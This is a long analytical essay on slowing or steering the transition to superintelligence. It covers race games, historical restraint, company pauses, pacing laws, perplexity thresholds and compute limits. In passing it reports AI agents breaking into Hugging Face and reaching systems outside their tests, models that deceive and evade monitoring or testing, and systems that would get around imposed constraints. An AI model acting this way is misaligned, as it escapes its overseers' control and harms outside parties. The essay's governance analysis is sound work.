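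Drago argues more convincingly that the timing is not fixed. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. AI also arrived early, partly because some choices behind it were not the most profitable. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return.

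### When people have held back

People can resist a valuable technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people have held back because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

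People can also neglect a valuable technology without meaning to. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Penicillin did arrive, though, so the example is better evidence that a technology can be delayed than that it might never be developed.

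Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint is easy when there are good substitutes, as coal and gas are for nuclear power. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because these have no good substitute and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But only nine countries have them today, far fewer than could build them. Restraint did not stop nuclear weapons from being built, but it was much better at limiting their spread. Limiting the spread of superintelligence would be little comfort, since a single builder might be enough to transform the world.

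**Human reproductive cloning.** In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported cloning monkeys, which made human cloning look more feasible, but nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

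Restraint on human cloning has lasted for nearly thirty years, even though many laboratories could attempt it and no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. Barnett and colleagues call this a genuine counterexample, but say we can learn little from it because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage. Drago objects that such replies make the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders can say of any undeveloped technology that its advantage was not decisive. He has a point about explanations given afterwards, but the theory could still be tested if its defenders said beforehand how large and how quick an advantage has to be.

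**The pause on recombinant DNA.** In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. Scientists largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, they replaced the pause with safety rules, which regulators later relaxed as the danger came to look smaller. By 1982 genetically engineered bacteria were producing insulin for sale. The pause did not stop the technology, but it changed how people developed it. Laboratories that complied gave up little, because the pause was short and their rivals were waiting too.

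**The Soviet biological weapons programme.** The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union helped draft the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no system of inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed such weapons as part of a programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had stopped their own programme.

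Four features might explain why restraint held in two of these cases and failed in the third.

| Case | Cost of going ahead | Visibility | Number of capable actors | Prize for going ahead alone | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Fairly low | Medium: a birth can be hidden, but fame requires publicity | Many laboratories | Small and distant | Has held |
| Recombinant DNA | Low | High: scientists wanted to publish | Dozens of laboratories | Large, but a short wait cost little | Held briefly, then became rules |
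| Soviet biological weapons | High | Low: vaccine factories use similar equipment | A few states | Large in the eyes of the military | Failed |
| Superintelligence | Very high, but falling | Medium: large data centres are hard to hide, better algorithms are not | A few leading companies, mostly in two countries | Very large and perhaps quick | Undecided |

Superintelligence is expensive to develop and few actors can attempt it, which makes restraint easier for now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a fixed AI workload becomes at least four times cheaper each year, which suggests that both advantages will shrink. The feature least favorable to restraint is the size of the prize, which seems to matter a great deal. People held back from cloning even though it was cheap and open to many, while restraint failed with biological weapons even though they were expensive and open to few. But three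 cases cannot establish a rule, and secrecy may be as good an explanation for the Soviet failure as the size of the prize. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading company can stop some of its work for a while, but not that every competitor would.

The reward for building superintelligence also depends on what it would do to its owner. Grace argues that if superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, there would be no economic pressure to build it, and people would need accurate information more than a treaty. She gives the example of eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without any agreement because almost nobody would benefit from it. Unlike with sand, however, people disagree widely about the danger of superintelligence.

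### When racing is the best reply

Grace uses three small games to examine the argument from competition. In each, two players decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes everything the other has, which is worth 10 units. The tables show your result first and your rival's second.

In the *arms race*, building carries no other danger.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
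|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **You build** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Building is better for you whatever your rival does, since it gets you 9 instead of 0 if your rival holds off and −1 instead of −10 if your rival builds. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both build and end up worse off than if neither had. Vinge's argument describes this game. An agreement could help only if it changed the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever broke it.

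In the *suicide race*, building superintelligence always destroys everything, so nobody has a reason to build it. In the *safety-or-suicide race*, which lies halfway between the two, building it has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **You build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now your best choice is to do what you expect your rival to do. If your rival holds back, you do better by holding back too, because you get 0 instead of −1. If your rival builds, you do better by building, because you get −6 instead of −10. The situation is therefore stable when both players hold back and also when both build.

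With the same payoffs, which of the two games you are playing depends on $p$, the chance that building destroys everything. Compared with holding back, building gains you $9 - 20p$ if your rival holds back and $9 - 10p$ if your rival builds. Building is therefore the better choice whatever your rival does when $p$ is below 45 per cent, and the worse choice whatever your rival does when $p$ is above 90 per cent. Between those values, building is better only if your rival builds too.

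Holding back can be fragile even in this middle range. If $q$ is the chance that your rival will build, your expected gain from building is

$$9 - 20p + 10pq$$

With $p$ at 50 per cent, this is positive whenever $q$ is above 20 per cent. Holding back therefore makes sense only if you are at least 80 per cent sure that your rival will too, although you would both prefer that nobody built. Alibek's recollection shows how hard it is to be that sure when neither side can see what the other is doing.

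Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that human extinction would be far worse than her 10 units. If extinction is instead a loss of 100 units, and losing to a rival is still a loss of 10, the gain from building when your rival holds back becomes $9 - 110p$. Racing is then the best choice whatever your rival does only when $p$ is below about 8 per cent. The gain when your rival builds remains $9 - 10p$, because you would die in the catastrophe whether or not you built. A greater fear of extinction therefore gives you a much stronger reason to hold back, but only if your rival holds back too.

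According to Grace, the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units, racing is the best choice at 5 per cent regardless of the rival, but at 10 per cent the best choice depends on what the rival does. Experts' uncertainty about the danger alone therefore makes it unclear which of these two games people are playing.

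These games also assume that a second builder adds no danger. If a race leaves everyone less time for safety work, joining one is worse than it appears in the tables. Grace built another model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The best reply is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because it is better for the rival to win with the benefit of half that safety work than for the player to win without any. This result depends on the rival using the work, and Grace says her models probably aren't very good.

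The players may also disagree about the danger. With the original payoffs, a player who puts $p$ at 5 per cent will build regardless of what others do. A rival who puts it at 60 per cent would prefer that nobody built, but will also build after learning this, because $9 - 10p$ is still positive. One confident player can start a race among cautious ones, and the more players there are, the more likely it is that at least one is confident. If each player independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is about 90 per cent with two players but only about 60 per cent with ten.

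When people's best choice depends on what they expect their rivals to do, a claim that superintelligence is inevitable can persuade them that their rivals will build it. That raises their estimate of $q$, and they may then build it too. Mechanize's founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to join the company and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago replies that AI progress depends on a small number of talented people, so a company that needs to hire them has an interest in persuading them that refusing would make no difference.

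## By what means could people slow or steer the transition?

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, so slowing the transition requires ways to slow several companies, and eventually several countries, together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They did not call for a slowdown yet. Sutskever, who also signed, commented that pacing would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

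The tools people need depend on the kind of race they are in. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a game in which two players each decide whether to let AI build its own successors. A player who does so gains 1, but the expected damage, $r$, falls on both players. If two such processes do twice the damage of one, each player gains $1 - r$ by starting, whatever the other does. Each therefore does better by starting whenever $r$ is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with $1 - 2r$, which is worse than if neither had started once $r$ is above one half. When $r$ is between one half and 1, the game works like Grace's arms race, and a promise to hold back needs penalties to enforce it.

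But perhaps the process is either safe or fatal for everyone, whoever starts it, so starting a second one adds no danger. In that case, if $r$ is above 1, the game works like Grace's safety-or-suicide race, and good evidence that the other side is holding back could be enough to keep both from starting.

### A company's own pause

A company can pause without anyone's permission and without a measure that its rivals accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a test. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's.

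| Company and month | What it stopped | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk settings | After several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI announced no end date in its November account |
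| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next leading model | Due to end in January 2027, but Anthropic may extend it |

The September pause followed several security incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

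Amodei announced Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks in an essay on the 30th. He said no incident had caused it and that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considered six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent that day, so investors evidently did not panic, though one day's trading can't show why the price rose.

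A company's own pause does not stop its competitors. If *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report on the website Freedom Bunker, is right, Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. A short pause may not even slow the company itself much. If Anthropic keeps buying computers and improving its algorithms during the pause, it can start a larger and more efficient training run in January.

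Amodei hopes that good conduct by one company will spread, because customers and job applicants will demand it from other companies. He calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this sometimes works, but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

### Evaluators inside the companies

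Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

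He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he expects researchers to learn a lot from an extra year or two. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

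The first step requires companies to give evaluators access and evaluators to find enough skilled staff. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they could enter offices, use internal systems, and publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to this step at once.

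METR's work at Anthropic shows the value of such access but also its limits, because Anthropic could redact what METR published. Evaluators also cannot stop a training run unless someone gives them that power. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the supervisors inside large American banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but has no legal force. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed it but pointed out that a single company that broke its promises could put the public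 at risk.

His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), therefore calls for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five principles: risk assessments before training or internal use, compulsory testing, evaluators at every leading company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and capability thresholds. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Other critics fear that established companies would shape the rules, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would spare them the cost of compliance but wouldn't stop their larger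 rivals from influencing the rules.

### A waiting period for automated research

Amodei's speed limit applies directly to the self-improvement loop. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety work but not for improving future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down a little. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

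Even these totals are upper limits, because the previous model can continue the research during the wait. If it works half as fast as the new one, a 14-day wait delays the company's research by only seven days. The delay is longest when a new model is far better than the last, which is also when people most need time to study it.

To enforce the rule, an agency would have to decide which models are "much more capable" and which research counts as safety work. The second is especially hard because a better way to supervise training can make a model both safer and more useful. The agency would also need to know how much of the research is done by AI. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report that share to the government.

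Full self-improvement is also hard to define, which complicates any rule against it. Conitzer was in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be sensible to go ahead. Its members first had to ask whether a loop still counts as self-improvement if people supply the hardware or approve each step. They listed many conditions, from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of alignment. Conitzer also doubts that approval would mean much if people approved whatever a superhuman system told them was safe. For example, he says, a judge deciding on bail may hesitate to overrule a computer's "high-risk" label.

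### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published a proposal by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 the company had already recommended shared standards and asked whether to slow development to study self-improving systems, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. The new proposal has two principles.

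The first means is to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. OpenAI reasons that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as people gain confidence in safety methods and become more capable themselves. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

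The second principle is that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. It has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Today's monitors check the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the example that companies might have to develop a successor to these monitors before they pass a threshold.

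OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers take a text that the model did not see in training and look at the probability it gave to each token before seeing it. They usually report the logarithm:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

- $N$ is the number of tokens in the text.
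- $x_i$ is the token that actually comes at position $i$.
- $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to that token after reading everything before it.

A lower score is better. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this score, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Pachocki gives the following scores. The middle columns assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

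| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37 per cent | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40 per cent | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47 per cent | A later model: groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50 per cent | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

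These scores are measured on OpenAI's own computer code. Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary tests because models soon get nearly everything right on those, while perplexity has remained informative across generations. A company can also measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone uses the model. He thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring will not keep up.

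### Can perplexity stand for capability?

Perplexity measures only what a model learned in pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning and other methods to bring out its abilities, and users can let it reason for longer or run many copies at once. None of this has to improve the pretrained model's perplexity. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity.

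A limit on perplexity could miss large improvements in AI models. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, despite almost three years of major improvements to OpenAI's models. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2. Companies that reached the limit would also have a strong reason to put more money into the later stages of training, where it would not apply.

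Comparing different companies' models is difficult too, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokens average four characters and its model has a loss of 0.8 per token, while another's average three and its model has a loss of 0.6. Both models lose 0.2 per character, so they predict equally well, but the second looks much better. Microsoft has suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead. It also made a direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 model with OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's text. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But if OpenAI shares that text with every company, some may train on it, and their results would no longer show how well their models predict new text.

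It is also unclear how much a given improvement in the score matters. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes three eighths of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same improvement removes only about an eighth. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring large gains in intelligence, but researchers have not been able to predict which ability will appear at which score.

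Perplexity is especially unsuitable for OpenAI's first principle, which concerns the distance between machines and people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly weak models beat people at this task, so a model's perplexity score does not show how far it exceeds human intelligence in general.

Perplexity would still be useful as an early warning. If it fell suddenly, a company would know to test the model thoroughly before going further, even if nobody knew what to expect. A limit on capability would need a second measure, taken on the finished system with its tools and plenty of computing power. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but models quickly outgrow those evaluations, and Pachocki expects future models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them. OpenAI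 also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Control of computing power

Governments could limit computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. They would need chip makers and data-centre operators to cooperate, and would have to track how many advanced chips exist, where they are and how large training runs are. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a limit of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running one.

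A fixed limit on computing operations becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues found for the past decade, the same number of operations will accomplish 27 times as much after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. Amodei prefers capability thresholds for domestic companies, although he has not proposed where to set them.

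Amodei does want the United States to restrict China's computing power by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment and ending remote access to data centres. American companies could then be more careful without losing their lead. This argument works only if they use the lead to improve safety, which an export ban doesn't require. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticised an earlier version of the plan, from June 2026, as Cold War logic. Chinese officials have said much the same about American chip controls for years. Export controls may therefore allow more time for Amodei's second step but make his third harder.

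### An agreement between states

An international agreement would have to bind at least the United States and China. Each side would need to know that the other was not secretly training a forbidden system. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty that had no inspections. Inspectors could look for large data centres by their buildings and electricity use, but this would get harder every year as computing became cheaper. If the cost of a fixed workload falls to a quarter each year, a forbidden training run costs a sixty-fourth as much after three years and may fit into a building that nobody thinks of inspecting.

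In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The two governments did not announce a limit on development. Talks could still help if the race is of Conitzer's second kind, in which both sides would rather hold back together. If each side would gain by cheating, the two governments would also need inspections and penalties.

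### Stopping before superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence rather than a slower race to build it. The ban would end only once there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Aguirre, who heads the institute, would forbid systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, and develop AI tools that lack at least one of the three.

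A prohibition spares everyone from having to work out how much superintelligence is safe. It also puts the burden of proof on the builders, as does OpenAI's second principle. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The two sides disagree mainly about who must be convinced. Under the prohibition, scientists in general and the public would have to agree, whereas OpenAI has not said who would judge a company's safeguards.

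Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, thinks people would lose great benefits, and believes companies can build AI safely. The first objection applies if only democratic countries halt, but not if China also halts and others can verify it. Whether such a halt could last is a separate dispute.

### Restricting access instead of intelligence

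Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, would restrict what systems can do and know instead of how intelligent they are. He summarises a system's effect on the world as

$$IKC + KC + C$$

where $I$ is intelligence, $K$ is relevant knowledge and $C$ is control, meaning the actions open to the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term stands for new discoveries, the second for known procedures and the third for access alone. Take a superintelligence with $I$ at 1, $K$ at 0.5 and $C$ at 0.1. Its total is 0.2. Halving its intelligence lowers the total only to 0.175, but halving its control lowers it to 0.1.

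Luuk also simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes them just as long. In a digital setting, where tests were quick, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because the delay adds the same time for both agents. For example, if one agent needs 10 days and another 90, a compulsory 40-day wait reduces the ratio from 9 to 2.6.

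The formula and the simulation illustrate Luuk's view more than they test it. He assumed that intelligence cannot shorten a test, and he acknowledges that the model leaves out competitive races and discovery by reasoning alone. He also accepts that control may fail in purely digital settings, where a system can act before anyone responds. For critical actions, he recommends physical keys and approval by several people. OpenAI's agents reached systems outside their tests more than once in 2026, so companies cannot yet assume that such boundaries will hold.

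Luuk argues against limits on intelligence because if takeoff is fast, no operator could make a running system less intelligent in time, and if it is slow, other controls have time to work. This is a good objection to reducing the intelligence of a system that is already improving itself, but a weaker one to OpenAI's thresholds, which companies would have to observe before training the system. Governments could limit both intelligence and permissions, since a company can restrict a model's permissions whatever its perplexity.

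### Not slowing down

Trump has argued for light rules because China might otherwise catch up. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that developers make it safe by working in the open. He also called the export controls a failure. Nvidia would lose sales under most plans for a slowdown, but his argument for openness has some merit because engineers find many faults only when people use a product.

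A slowdown that postponed cures would also lead to deaths, even if nobody could identify the victims. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a good argument for speed as long as people can survive their failures and learn from them, but not if one failure could be catastrophic and permanent.

### Keeping options open

The research organisation RAND does not recommend committing to any one of these courses yet. Its proposal for American policy, "Freedom of Action", compares seven strategies whose merits depend on facts that nobody knows, according to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*.

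| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it would make most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress rivals | One country can gain and keep a decisive lead |
| Co-development | Build superintelligence with other countries, including China, under shared control | Countries can cooperate, and people can coexist with superintelligence |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased releases and recovery from incidents | People can coexist with advanced AI |
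| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds | The danger is close, and countries can agree on restraint |
| Deterrence | Halt its own development above set thresholds and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | The danger is close, and governments can suppress rival programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build self-sustaining settlements protected against AI | Prevention has failed, and coexistence is impossible |
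| Acceleration | Let markets and rapid trial and error produce safety | The danger is distant, or people are in more danger without advanced AI |

RAND favors funding measures now that would help under several of these strategies: safety research, ways to monitor AI developers and verify agreements, security agencies that understand AI, and crisis plans. Clark, who works for Anthropic and is not neutral, thinks American policy in practice is mostly acceleration, which he compares to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes.

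Keeping options open is sensible when the facts are this uncertain, but some options may be lost without early preparation. A government can decide to accelerate at any time, whereas a moratorium needs inspectors, working verification methods and some trust between rivals. These may take years to build, and if takeoff is fast, it may be too late to start once the danger becomes clear.

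## How much would the outcome depend on human choices and human wisdom?

Every strategy in RAND's comparison assumes that what people decide now will still matter after machines have surpassed them. That is true only if a decision changes the situation in which superintelligence arrives and nothing later reverses the change. Wisdom matters only if people can also tell beforehand which decision is better. Vinge doubted that they always could, comparing their position to choosing a nudge that starts an avalanche. If they can't, human choices might determine the whole future without human wisdom contributing anything to it.

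### Would the first goals persist?

People would influence the outcome most directly through the goals of the first systems. An agent usually has a reason to preserve its goals, as Bostrom and later the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argued, so early goals could last. But an agent would protect the goals it actually has, which may not be the ones its designers intended.

An agent does not protect a rule that merely restrains it in the same way. *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (2025) argues that an advanced system would see constraints imposed from outside as things to change or get around. A system that wants people to be able to correct it might therefore build successors that want this too, but one that only tolerates correction has a reason not to make its successors correctable.

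Even a system that tried to pass on its goals could fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on the original goals intact and that nobody repairs a failure. The chance that the goals survive $n$ generations is $0.99^n$, which is 90 per cent after ten generations but only 37 per cent after a hundred. If the chance per generation is 99.9 per cent, the goals still have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a hundred generations.

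This result depends on the number of generations, not the number of years, so slowness alone does not preserve goals. A slow takeoff helps because it gives people time to examine each generation and fix what has gone wrong. In a fast takeoff, AI systems would have to make the fixes, so the outcome would depend much more on the goals of the first systems.

Perfect inheritance of human goals may not be desirable. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) doubts that an exact copy of any set of human goals would be coherent, since human goals are ambiguous and keep changing. It proposes giving systems metagoals, which are goals about how to manage their other goals, to keep those other goals stable or make them change only gradually. People could follow gradual change more easily, but over enough generations the goals could still become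 anything.

### Which technologies come first

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture implies that people can't avoid a dangerous technology forever if science continues. In *Superintelligence* he argues that they can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing down technologies that increase the risk of an existential catastrophe and speeding up those that reduce it.

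For example, he says a well-behaved superintelligence could remove most of the danger of advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both dangers and the total risk is 19 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10 per cent.

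Bostrom also distinguishes dangers that build up while a situation lasts, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, from dangers that come with a single transition. Waiting increases the total danger of the first kind, but it can reduce the second if people use the time to prepare. A slowdown is therefore worth more when people have safety work to do during it.

Once a fast takeoff had begun, people would have little chance to change the order in which technologies arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They think it would speed up some kinds of research far more than others, so weapons might arrive before the protection against them, as with Chan and colleagues' viruses and vaccines. Existing protections would then matter more, and they suggest stockpiles of protective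 equipment, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors and systems that track new pathogens. In a slow takeoff, governments could wait to see which dangers appeared and shift funding to address them.

### How many actors hold power

Speed also affects how many countries or companies have a say. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model in which an economy grows as

$$E(t) = e^{t^n}$$

where $t$ is time and $n$ sets the type of growth. A leader that is $c$ units of time ahead on the same path is larger than its rival by a factor of $e^{(t+c)^n - t^n}$. If $n$ is 1, growth is exponential and this factor never changes. With $c$ at 1, the leader is always 2.7 times as large. If $n$ is 2, growth is faster than exponential, and the leader is 20 times as large at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2, although both follow exactly the same path.

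The model leaves out theft, imitation and redistribution, which would help rivals catch up, but it shows why the distribution of power at the start could matter much more in a fast takeoff. AI could also remove an old check on rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can desert him, but an automated army might obey whoever controls it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

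The computer scientist Stephen Casper fears a few very powerful companies more than rogue machines. In his interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he supports a pause but wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. His fear is a good reason to doubt that alignment is enough, since a perfectly obedient machine would make its owner stronger, but a weaker reason to abandon alignment research, because a machine that obeyed nobody would not serve the public either. Casper worries less about that possibility, partly because he thinks intelligence may have a fairly low ceiling.

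### Institutions that nobody can change

Present choices would matter most if AI could lock in their results. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy the texts exactly. Each new generation still has to interpret them and decide whether to obey, but a regime run by AI might not depend on either step. It could store its values in machines, copy them, and use AI surveillance to find dissenters. States might also sign treaties that automated forces would uphold indefinitely, which could keep the peace or make a bad settlement permanent.

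*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which systems of government in 2050 still follow the values of 2026, even though people's values have changed. The scenario is speculative, but values have often changed a lot in a few decades. A fast takeoff would tend to entrench whatever institutions existed when it began. A slow one would allow more time to amend them, though people could also lose their influence gradually.

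Avoiding lock-in may take less wisdom than choosing the right values. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing authority to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have lost every realistic means of getting it back. People who keep such means can recover from some mistakes.

### Idealised reflection

Bostrom sees the risk of locking in the wrong values as a reason not to write down a list of values at all. He discusses Yudkowsky's proposal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which people would instruct a superintelligence to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act only where those idealised wishes agree.

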